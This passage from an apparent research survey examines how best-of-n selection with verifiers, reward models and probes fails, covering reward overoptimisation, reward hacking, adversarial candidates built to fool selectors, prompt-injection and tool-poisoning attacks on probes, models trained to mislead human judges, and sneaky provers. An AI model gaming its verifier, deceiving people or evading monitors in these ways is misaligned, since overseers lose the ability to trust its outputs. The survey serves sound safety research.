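With Gaussian errors, a higher score always makes an answer more likely to be correct, so best-of-n keeps improving. With Laplace errors, each extra unit of error is less likely by the same factor, so a score of 10 is no better evidence than a score of 2, and accuracy levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score is most likely the result of a large error. In large pools, the probability that the selected answer is correct therefore falls back towards 50%, the accuracy of a random sample, and the gains from selection disappear. Gui and colleagues prove that these limits hold for any bounded measure of quality, provided the errors are independent of it.

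In the last column, that independence no longer holds. A wrong answer is now more likely than a right one to reach a score of 5, although right answers still score higher on average. Gui and colleagues show that with Gaussian errors whose width depends on quality, as n grows, best-of-n comes to return answers of whatever quality has the widest errors. If bad answers have the widest errors, selection becomes worse than choosing at random. This case seems the most relevant to learned selectors, because wrong answers can differ from everything in the training data in many more ways than right ones can.

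Yano and colleagues calculate roughly when the damage begins if the scores of right and wrong answers are both Gaussian. Let the means be μ_c for right answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and the standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. More samples help at first if μ_c is larger than μ_w, but they eventually hurt if σ_w is larger than σ_c. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

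With means one unit apart, a difference of 0.5 in standard deviation gives an n* of about 7, and a difference of 0.25 gives about 3,000. The formula is only a guide to the order of magnitude, and accuracy usually peaks at a different pool size. Still, a modest error in estimating the spread of the wrong answers' scores could change a safe pool size several hundredfold.

When a selector's errors have heavy tails, best-of-n can peak at a small pool size. For Student-t errors and a generator that is right half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate a best pool size of 5 with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and 22 to 24 with 5. As the degrees of freedom increase, the tails get lighter and the peak moves toward pools too large to use in practice. In their simulations, a stronger correlation between score and quality delayed the peak from 12 samples to 32 and reduced the later loss but did not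 eliminate it. In another simulation, where errors were largest on bad answers, best-of-n declined after 32 samples even though the selector ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

They also show that a selector with mostly Gaussian errors and a tiny share of heavy-tailed ones must eventually return to random accuracy as the pool grows. The smaller the share, the larger the pool needed to reveal it, so no test on a finite pool can rule out a later decline.

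The limit is simpler for questions with short answers, because the generator can produce only a finite set of names or numbers. Once the pool contains all of them, best-of-n always returns the one with the highest score. As the pool grows, accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions whose highest-scoring answer is correct.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

Much of the evidence on large pools comes from reward models, which predict how much people will like a response. They select answers as verifiers do, but they usually learn from people's choices between two responses instead of from labels of right and wrong. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Researchers had often seen reward models fail in this way before Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

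Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. This model labelled about 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used each proxy to select among n responses and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

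They measured the amount of selection by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the selected responses have moved from the generator's usual ones. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score was

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and back to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence. A proxy whose gain peaked at 54 responses would, by this formula, take about 440,000 to lose it all. That is a much gentler decline than in the invented example above.

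Larger proxies and more training data gave a higher peak and less decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but overoptimisation was no worse.

Gao and colleagues argue that well-behaved independent noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's score, but would not make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to selected responses that lie outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They do not expect their results to cover deliberate manipulation of the proxy, because their models were too weak for it, and they warn that the formulas might fail for models capable of it.

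They had no clear formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues tried pools of up to 8,192 responses per prompt and found the size with the best average gold score. That best score grew as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M did not fit.

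More data therefore helps, but slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. In their theory, the safe amount of selection with a proxy, measured by KL divergence, grows with log M. For best-of-n, the safe number of candidates therefore grows roughly as a power of M. A pool size that suits one selector can be too large for another of the same design trained on fewer examples.

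### How often more samples do harm

Gui and colleagues checked how common the problem is among existing reward models. They paired 13 of them with each of five tasks (competition maths, graduate-level science questions, general exam questions, short Python programs and instruction-following), giving 65 pairs. Each prompt had 32 responses from four models released in 2024. For each pair, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average of all 32. The difference, or tail excess, is negative when the highest-scoring responses are less accurate than average.

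The tail excess was negative for only six of the 65 pairs, all on MBPP+, the programming task. Most pairs showed no downturn up to 32 samples. The table lists the six exceptions.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best pool size | Accuracy lost by 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
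| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Eurus-RM-7B is the only reward model that meets the strict definition of a downturn, a clear rise followed by a clear fall. It loses 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.0). The four models with a best pool size of 1 rank fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so even a second sample makes the result worse. Yano and colleagues' condition for going from one sample to two predicts this. These four models judge code poorly, and an ordinary ranking test would have shown that. Nemotron is one of them, despite its 340 billion parameters.

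The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include a written explanation. They were less likely to include examples or tests. Gui and colleagues did not test whether any of these features caused the high scores.

Whether a selector helps or harms can depend on which model writes the candidates. The responses that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. The other five models in the table also had a positive tail excess for some generators and a negative one for others.

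Gui and colleagues then tried to prevent the losses by capping the pool size. They split each task's prompts into two halves and measured the tail excess on one half. If the excess was negative, they chose the pool size that worked best on that half; otherwise they kept all 32 samples. They measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. Compared with always using 32 samples, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points on the six problem pairs and 0.85 points over all 65. Nearly all of the overall gain comes from those six pairs. For four of them, the best cap over all the prompts is a single sample, which is equivalent to not using the selector.

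Setting such a cap requires responses with known labels, ideally from the same generator. The tail excess predicted where a cap would help (AUC 0.983), but the share of correctly ranked pairs did almost as well (0.972), and the difference was not statistically clear. The main advantage of looking at the top of the ranking is that it also indicates the pool sizes at which trouble will start. The pools held only 32 responses, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

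A further test used 256 answers per maths problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four other reward models. None showed a clear downturn on GSM8K or on harder competition problems when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answer, one of them, Tulu-3 8B, did decline on the competition problems, peaking at 4 samples and losing 6.0 points by 256. The clear decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing question was not the whole cause. Presenting the answer as if a user had written it may have made it an unfamiliar input for the reward model.

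*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the opposite for GSM8K, where several standard versions of best-of-n improved and then got worse as the pool grew. The same questions can therefore give either result, depending on the selector and the generator.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

Selection by highest score is also spreading to robots. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed n short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence, scored it for safety and progress, and selected the one with the highest score. The experiment ran entirely in simulation, so Khattar and colleagues could score the chosen sequence again without error.

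Researchers deliberately put errors into the verifier, either by adding random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. In a task where the robot had to put an apple on a plate, position noise caused the verifier's score for the chosen movement to rise as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 50, while the movement's true score fell. In a task with a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the verifier's score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the frying pan task with the faulty verifier, although it could do so every time with an error-free one.

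Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks because they show the effect strongly, and each result rests on ten attempts. Over all 60 test cases and all three kinds of error, selection still helped. With the faulty verifier, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of attempts the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With the error-free verifier, these shares were 49.8% and 4.5%. The faulty verifier kept about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

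Khattar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which discards every movement that the verifier predicts to be unsafe and then takes the remaining one with the most progress. Under position noise, this rule still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The verifier had predicted all of these movements to be safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have removed them.

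## What happens when the candidates are chosen to mislead

An adversary with access to the selector can write wrong answers, score them privately and submit only those that score highest, so a pool of two candidates can be as dangerous as a pool of a hundred.

### The selection game

Suppose a pool holds one right answer and m wrong ones from an adversary. The selector succeeds only if the right answer outscores all m. Let F_wrong(s) be the probability that a wrong answer scores below s. If the wrong answers' scores are independent, a right answer with score s beats all of them with probability F_wrong(s)^m. Averaging over the right answer's possible scores gives

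P(success) = ∫ F_wrong(s)^m dF_right(s),

where F_right is the distribution of the right answer's score. With m = 1, this is the AUC. If the pool holds several right answers, the distribution of the highest right score takes the place of F_right, since only one of them has to win. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves a close relative of this formula for natural pools, where the numbers of right and wrong answers also vary by chance.

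If the scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of right answers follow one with the same spread but a mean of 1.5, the AUC is 0.86. This is about what Orgad and colleagues' probe reached on TriviaQA.

| Wrong answers | Chance that the right answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 29 | 32% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

With ten wrong answers, the highest score among them has a median of about 1.5, the same as the average score of a right answer, so at least one of them outscores the right answer about half the time. With 100 wrong answers, the median rises to 2.46.

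An adversary who drafts 100 wrong answers and submits only the top scorer has the same odds as one who submits all 100, because the right answer has to beat the best of them either way. A selector with an AUC of 0.86 then fails 82% of the time, although it looks fairly safe with only two answers in the pool. The failure rate depends on how many drafts the adversary could try, which we can't tell from the size of the pool. To pick the right answer 90% of the time against 100 drafts, the selector would need mean scores for right and wrong answers about 3.9 standard deviations apart, which is an AUC of 0.997. Even an AUC of 0.99 gives only 77%.

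These figures assume normal curves, and heavier error tails would change them. Without that assumption, an AUC of A only places the chance of success between A^m and A. Each right answer outscores some share of the wrong answers to the same question. The AUC is the average of these shares, and the chance of success is the average of their m-th powers. At the lower end, every right answer outscores 86% of the wrong ones, and ten drafts cut success to 21%. At the upper end, the right answer outscores every wrong answer on 86% of questions and none on the rest, so success stays at 86% however many drafts are added. Both selectors have the same AUC, so an ordinary test that reports only the AUC would not show the difference.

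The formula also assumes independent drafts. An adversary who only rewords one idea gains less from 100 tries than the formula predicts, and one who uses each score to improve the next draft gains more. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a related task. A fact-checking classifier with the right evidence judged 94.3% of original claims correctly, 76.4% of reworded claims on average, and 16.4% when an attacker picked the rewording of each claim that worked best against the classifier.

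### Repetition hurts voting and variety hurts probes

A greedy answer fixed beforehand is often wrong, but its error rate stays the same whatever candidates an adversary adds to the pool. The other selection rules can all get worse, though in different ways.

One convincing new answer rarely changes the result of a majority vote, but enough copies of a wrong answer will win it. Natural pools can already contain such repetition when the model often makes the same mistake. On competition maths problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that majority vote stays near 43% while coverage rises to 98%.

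A probe, by contrast, is more vulnerable to many different wrong answers than to many copies of one. Copies get nearly the same score, so they add almost nothing to m. When Orgad and colleagues' model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, the probe had to rank Blaenavon above only one distinct wrong answer. This helps explain why probes do well where one mistake dominates the samples, but such results are weak evidence of how well a probe would do against 29 different wrong answers.

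Likelihood ranking has a safeguard that learned selectors lack. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to at most 1, so no wrong answer can outscore a right one whose probability is above one half, however long the adversary searches. In the Wollstonecraft example, the four different answers in the pool have a total probability of 0.789, which leaves 0.211 for everything else. No new answer could beat Thomas Paine at 0.294. Likelihood ranking gets the question wrong, but an adversary can't make it any more wrong. (Averaging the probability per token removes this safeguard, because those averages have no fixed total.)

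Likelihood can mislead because some falsehoods are more probable than the truth. *TruthfulQA* (2021) collects 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and larger models of that time answered them less truthfully than smaller ones. *LoFiT* (2024) describes one standard way of scoring the benchmark, which ranks a hard pool of four or five answers by the log probability the model assigns to each. The model gets credit only if the single true answer ranks first. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) shows that probes can have the same problem. Linear probes trained to predict how probable a text is could accurately tell true statements from false ones on datasets where truth and probability went together, but did worse than chance on datasets where they diverged.

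P(True) judges each candidate separately, so the selection game applies to it as it does to a probe. The adversary may not need access to the judging model. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of the wrong answers to 500 competition maths problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, so a wrong answer that fools one judge has a fair chance of fooling another.

### When a selector falls below the greedy answer

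Let g be the accuracy of greedy decoding. Among the questions it gets wrong, let f be the share that the selector fixes, and among those it gets right, let h be the share that the selector spoils. The selection advantage is

(1 − g)f − gh,

which is negative when h/f exceeds (1 − g)/g. If greedy decoding is right 60% of the time, the selector can spoil right answers at up to two-thirds of the rate at which it fixes wrong ones. At 90%, it can spoil them at only one-ninth of that rate. A better generator therefore makes selection riskier, since there are more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

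If every pool contains a right answer and the selector's chance of picking it is the same on all questions, the selector is less accurate than greedy decoding when P(success) is below g, greedy decoding's accuracy. In the normal-score example with g at 60%, this takes six wrong answers, which lower P(success) to 58%. With g at 90%, one wrong answer is enough, even if the adversary didn't select it for its score.

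An adversary can cancel the selector's gain by attacking only some of the questions. Let g be the accuracy without the selector and s the selector's accuracy on natural pools. If the adversary attacks a random share of the questions and always succeeds, the gain disappears once that share reaches 1 − g/s. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues' probe raised accuracy from 63% to 71%, so attacks on 11% of questions would cancel the gain. The figure is also 11% for Gekhman and colleagues' probe, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the TriviaQA probe still chose a correct answer on 18% of the attacked questions, as in the normal-score example with 100 drafts, the adversary would have to attack 15% of all questions.

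### Hard pools change which verifier looks best

Few studies of answer selection use adversarially chosen candidates, but those with hard candidates show that results depend heavily on the kind of wrong answer. Probes have very different AUCs for different kinds of error. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) measured what happens when someone chooses a verifier by testing it on the wrong kind of error.

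The verifiers in this study were models that judge statements about videos. Each of the 400 videos had one true statement and two false ones. For example, if the true statement said that some jars were partly hidden when a phone first appeared, one false statement said the phone never appeared, and the other said the jars were in full view. A verifier can reject the first false statement just by noticing the phone, but to reject the second it has to check whether the jars were partly hidden.

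InternVL3.5-38B was the best verifier on denials, while Qwen3-VL-32B was usually the best on changed details. InternVL rejected 86.5% of the denials with the video and 74.6% without it, so most of its success came from the wording. Across eight combinations of model and answering method, choosing a verifier by its accuracy on denials lowered accuracy on changed details by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 15.3).

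The choice also mattered for selection. A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote five answers to each question, and each verifier picked one.

| Selector | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None (first sample) | 44.0% |
| InternVL, the choice based on denials | 47.8–48.5% |
| Qwen, the choice based on changed details | 53.3–53.5% |
| Perfect selector | 72.3–72.5% |

*The ranges allow for a few answers whose correctness is unknown.*

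Choosing by the wrong test therefore lost about half of the possible gain from these verifiers, because the generator rarely denied events. Of 100 wrong answers that people labelled, 73 got a detail wrong and only 3 denied the event. In this case the harder test was also the more realistic one. No fixed test is realistic against an adversary, because the adversary can look for whatever kind of error the test left out.

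A more controlled experiment used a puzzle about an object hidden under one of three shuffled cups and a similar puzzle with switches. Some false accounts started in a visibly wrong position, while others started and ended correctly and were wrong only in between. In the six combinations of model and puzzle that met Weng and Huang's criteria, verifiers ranked the true account above those with a wrong start 85% to 96% of the time, but above those wrong only in between just 46% to 58% of the time, close to guessing.

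The models failed partly because of how they gave their verdicts. In a stricter version of the test, a verifier had to pick the right account for each of two videos, where the right account for one was the wrong account for the other. Three of the four models succeeded on fewer than 10% of pairs when they answered directly and on 70% to 100% when they wrote out their reasoning first. On ordinary videos, where a model first has to find the event, written reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. A poor result on a hard pool can thus come from the answering method as well as from a lack of ability, and a method that helps on one kind of pool may not help on another.

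### An audit of seven faulty verifiers

A verifier's error is usually hard to measure because the true scores are unknown. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using small programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each program decides from ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and a language model explains a decision by naming the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision, and therefore how good the explanation is.

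The true score is highest when an explanation includes all the features that matter and no others. If three features matter and an explanation includes those three plus five more, its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made faulty versions of this exact verifier. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. This is like one minus an AUC, except that the explanations came from a deliberate mixture of faithful, incomplete, padded and irrelevant ones. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which started with a true score of 0.731, against each version. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two training runs.

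| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the named features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall, ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Cannot tell three similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
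| Lacks one rule of the program | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

*The judge's selection error comes from a different set of cases, the ones used for training.*

The verifier that checks only the decision chooses explanations no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. Many verifiers for maths and code also check only the final answer.

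The sufficiency check makes a mistake that is easier to exploit. It measures whether the features an explanation names are enough to settle the decision, and all ten together always are. An explanation that names all ten therefore gets the top score, and a precise one can at best tie with it. The selection error of 0.208 is an average over many kinds of explanation, but an adversary who knows the rule would submit only the kind that names every feature, and would need only one draft.

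The recall check and the verifier that misreads 15% of features have almost the same selection error, about 0.14, but an adversary can make the recall check fail every time by adding irrelevant features. The verifier fails at random, so it may misjudge a text once and judge it correctly the next time, unless its score for a given text is fixed and the adversary can see that score.

### Generators trained against a fixed verifier

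The last column of the table gives results for training that raised the verifier's score without anyone trying to deceive the verifier. Under the sufficiency check, the model learned to pad its answers, and the average number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on unseen programs while the true score fell to 0.667.

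Randomly misreading 15% of features lowered the true score about as much as padding did, but it lowered the noisy verifier's own score even further, which would have alerted a developer. With padding, the verifier's score was excellent, so a developer would have had no warning. Padding also did harm in all ten runs of a second implementation, though much less (0.02 to 0.10, against 0.22 in the original runs), and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference.

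Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens for a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The generator's true accuracy is c = p(1 − q), and its rate of change during training is

c′ = (1 − q)p′ − pq′.

Training raises p, but accuracy still falls if the loss from a rising share of errors among accepted answers, pq′, exceeds the gain from wider acceptance, (1 − q)p′. Suppose the verifier at first accepts 60% of answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so accuracy is 54%. Later it accepts 80%, of which 40% are wrong. The reward has risen by 20 points, while accuracy has dropped to 48%. The verifier hasn't changed, but it has become a much worse selector on this generator's samples, because a random pick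 among the accepted answers is now right 60% of the time, down from 90%.

Two effects increase q. Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Also, whatever makes right answers more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors even more likely than right answers. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and limit accepted errors, so the decline is not inevitable.

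Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot show whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so with the same verifier it produces the same answers, rewards and gradients whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. A monitor that uses only this record cannot distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to check accepted answers independently.

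A verifier's errors do much more harm when the generator can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi (2026) draw this conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. In one study, a model trained with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped at random scored 72.0% on competition maths, compared with 75.9% without flips. A different model collapsed at 30%. In another study, a verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

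A verifier can also miss more wrong answers even when no generator has been trained to fool it. The survey describes a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger generator's. A selection advantage measured with one generator may therefore not hold for a newer one.

The mistakes that training encourages can fool people too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human judgments. Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but people with three minutes per question accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. In programming, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. They also tested a probe that had detected deliberately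 planted flaws in another model's programs with an AUC of 0.993, but it did no better than chance on the errors that arose from ordinary training.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used probes both to select answers and to train a generator. Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote long factual texts, and when one probe flagged a likely false claim, the model proposed ways to correct or withdraw it. Other probes scored these proposals. On natural pools, selection by probe kept improving up to 256 proposals, where it was nearly 15 points ahead of selection by the model's own grades.

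They then trained the model for 360 steps to raise the probes' scores, and its proposals improved along with their scores. Two precautions probably helped. The probes used activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations. The reward also required legible, relevant text. After training, selection worked equally well with activations from the frozen model or the trained one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results by much the same procedure that had produced the probes' training labels, so the evaluation would miss any errors its judgments shared with those labels. Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might still teach the model to evade the probes.

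The detector's quality seems to be one of the deciding factors. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studies lie detectors that help label a model's training data. It recommends using them only when they catch more than 90% of lies, the model is strongly limited in how far it can drift from an honest reference model, and the training method doesn't encourage the model to explore new behaviour.

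### The missing test of probes

No published study appears to have measured how often a correctness probe selects a right answer when an adversary chooses the candidates to fool it. Researchers have shown that attackers can evade other monitors that use activations, so access to a model's internals does not by itself protect a probe.

The closest test covers AI agents that use tools. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary runs to predict whether an agent's next action would be wrong, then tested them on runs where an attacker interfered with the agent. The table compares the probes' AUC for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with that of a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about the tokens of its action.

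| Condition | Probe | Token uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| Instructions hidden in data | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Poisoned tools | 0.731 | 0.759 |
| Overridden system instructions | 0.431 | 0.758 |

In the last condition, the probe tended to rate wrong actions as safer than right ones, while token uncertainty did not change. The other two attacks did not reduce the probe's performance, and its performance declined much less with two other models under the same override. Bhandari and Lingthep don't know what caused the reversal.

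This result suggests a risk for answer selection but does not demonstrate it. The attacks targeted the agent, and nobody searched for actions that would score well with the probe. The probe also used activations from just before the model wrote its action, so it could not rank several candidate actions for the same step.

Indirect evidence suggests that wording could matter too. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements by adding typos, using unusual word order or translating them into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the wording became less familiar to the model, even though the researchers trained new probes on the rewritten statements. The AUC of P(True) fell faster than that of the probes. But an adversary usually controls only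 the wording of its own candidates, and it needs a wrong answer that scores very high, which is harder than making scores less reliable in general.

A direct test would not be difficult to run.

1. Train a probe in the usual way, freeze it, and record its selection advantage on natural pools.
2. Have a second model draft 1,000 different wrong answers to each of about 2,000 new questions. They must be of the right type, so that a question about a person gets a name.
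3. Put the same right answer into every version of a question's pool. In the hard version, add wrong answers picked without the probe's scores. In the adversarial version, add the top scorer among 1, 10, 100 or all 1,000 drafts.
4. Repeat the adversarial version with an adversary who sees only the scores of a different probe, trained on other questions or another model.
5. Run greedy decoding, majority vote, likelihood and P(True) on the same questions.

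Because the hard and adversarial pools draw on the same drafts, any difference between them comes from the use of the probe's scores. The probe's success at each number of drafts can then be compared with what the selection formula predicts from score distributions in natural pools. If the probe does much worse than predicted, the drafts include high-scoring wrong answers that the generator seldom produces on its own. Testing several probes would also show whether the best one on natural pools is still the best under attack.

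Two further controls would help explain the result: a selector that uses only surface features, like the one in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, and a probe that processes the answer without the question.

The labels need special care. Suppose 1% of the drafts marked wrong are actually right, perhaps because they use an unlisted name for the same person. A set of 100 drafts marked wrong then has a 63% chance of containing at least one right answer. A good probe will tend to score the mislabeled draft highly, so the adversary will often submit it, and the test will count a correct choice as a failure. People would therefore have to check every answer marked wrong that the probe selects.

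## Training selectors on deceptive candidates

Training a verifier on deceptive answers can prepare it for mistakes that its own generator seldom makes. A fixed set of these answers would soon go out of date, because an adversary can look for whatever the retrained verifier still misses. Prover-verifier games therefore train the adversary too, alternating between it and the verifier for several rounds.

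### Completeness and soundness

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took the idea from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that the answer to a question is yes. The verifier earns its reward for answering correctly. The prover earns its reward whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not yes is right. A good verifier has two properties:

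- **Completeness:** if the right answer is yes, there is a proof that the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the right answer is no, the verifier accepts no proof at all, whoever writes it.

A verifier that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything is sound but not complete. Completeness requires the verifier to accept at least one proof of each true claim, while soundness requires it to reject every purported proof of a false one. Testing can therefore find soundness failures but can't rule them out.

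Both properties carry over to answer selection. If a pool contains a correct answer in a form that a sound verifier accepts, the verifier will select a correct answer no matter what else an adversary adds.

### Why the verifier has to move first

Moving first means committing to a strategy that the other player can respond to. A strategy here is a trained network, which determines how the prover writes proofs or how the verifier judges them. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and when the question appears. An equilibrium is a state in which neither player gains by changing its strategy. Only two of the eight versions give a complete and sound verifier at every equilibrium.

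| Order of play | Versions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover does and before the question appears | 2 | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then the question appears | 1 | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | 1 | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Question appears before the verifier commits | 4 | The verifier memorises one answer |

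If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can learn which messages tend to accompany false claims, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing about the answer. If both commit at once, the verifier may ignore every message while the prover sends useless ones, and neither gains by changing alone. If the verifier already has the question when it commits, it can choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that question, and never check a proof.

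The order that works is also the one a deployed selector faces, since the adversary starts its search after the selector's training has ended.

A verifier can reach high accuracy during training by recognising the prover's habits instead of checking its proofs. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it. In one task, a small image contains a red or blue plus sign, and the prover always argues for the same colour. The verifier can process only part of the image, so it relies on the prover to point to the right place. After training, the verifier accepted every true claim and rejected about 99% of false ones, even when an optimiser adjusted the prover's messages directly. A verifier trained with a prover that was always helpful accepted every false claim.

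### Helpful and sneaky solutions to maths problems

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the prover-verifier game to written solutions in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used models from the GPT-4 family, and their main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems came from GSM8K and 100,000 synthetic examples generated by ChatGPT. They trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. One model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its prompt.

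1. Sample solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones from each.
2. Train a fresh verifier to score right solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. Train a fresh copy of the prover by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
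4. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture for the next verifier.

Only the solutions carry over between rounds. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a trick that works in one round fails in the next, so the prover has to find a new one.

The exact reward mattered. For each problem and role, the training program subtracts the average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution that scores below average earns −1. One that scores above average earns the difference if its answer suits the role and loses that amount if it doesn't. In the sneaky role, a solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is wrong and −0.8 if it is right.

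Kirchner and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty for every solution that didn't suit its role. The two roles kept writing in recognisably different styles, and the verifier's robustness did not improve steadily. They suspect the verifier learned to identify which role wrote a solution instead of finding the errors. With the original reward, a small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but its accuracy was near chance in the last round.

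### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the verifier moves first, an equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness. Their definition of completeness is stricter than usual because the helpful prover must solve every problem correctly as well as convince the verifier.

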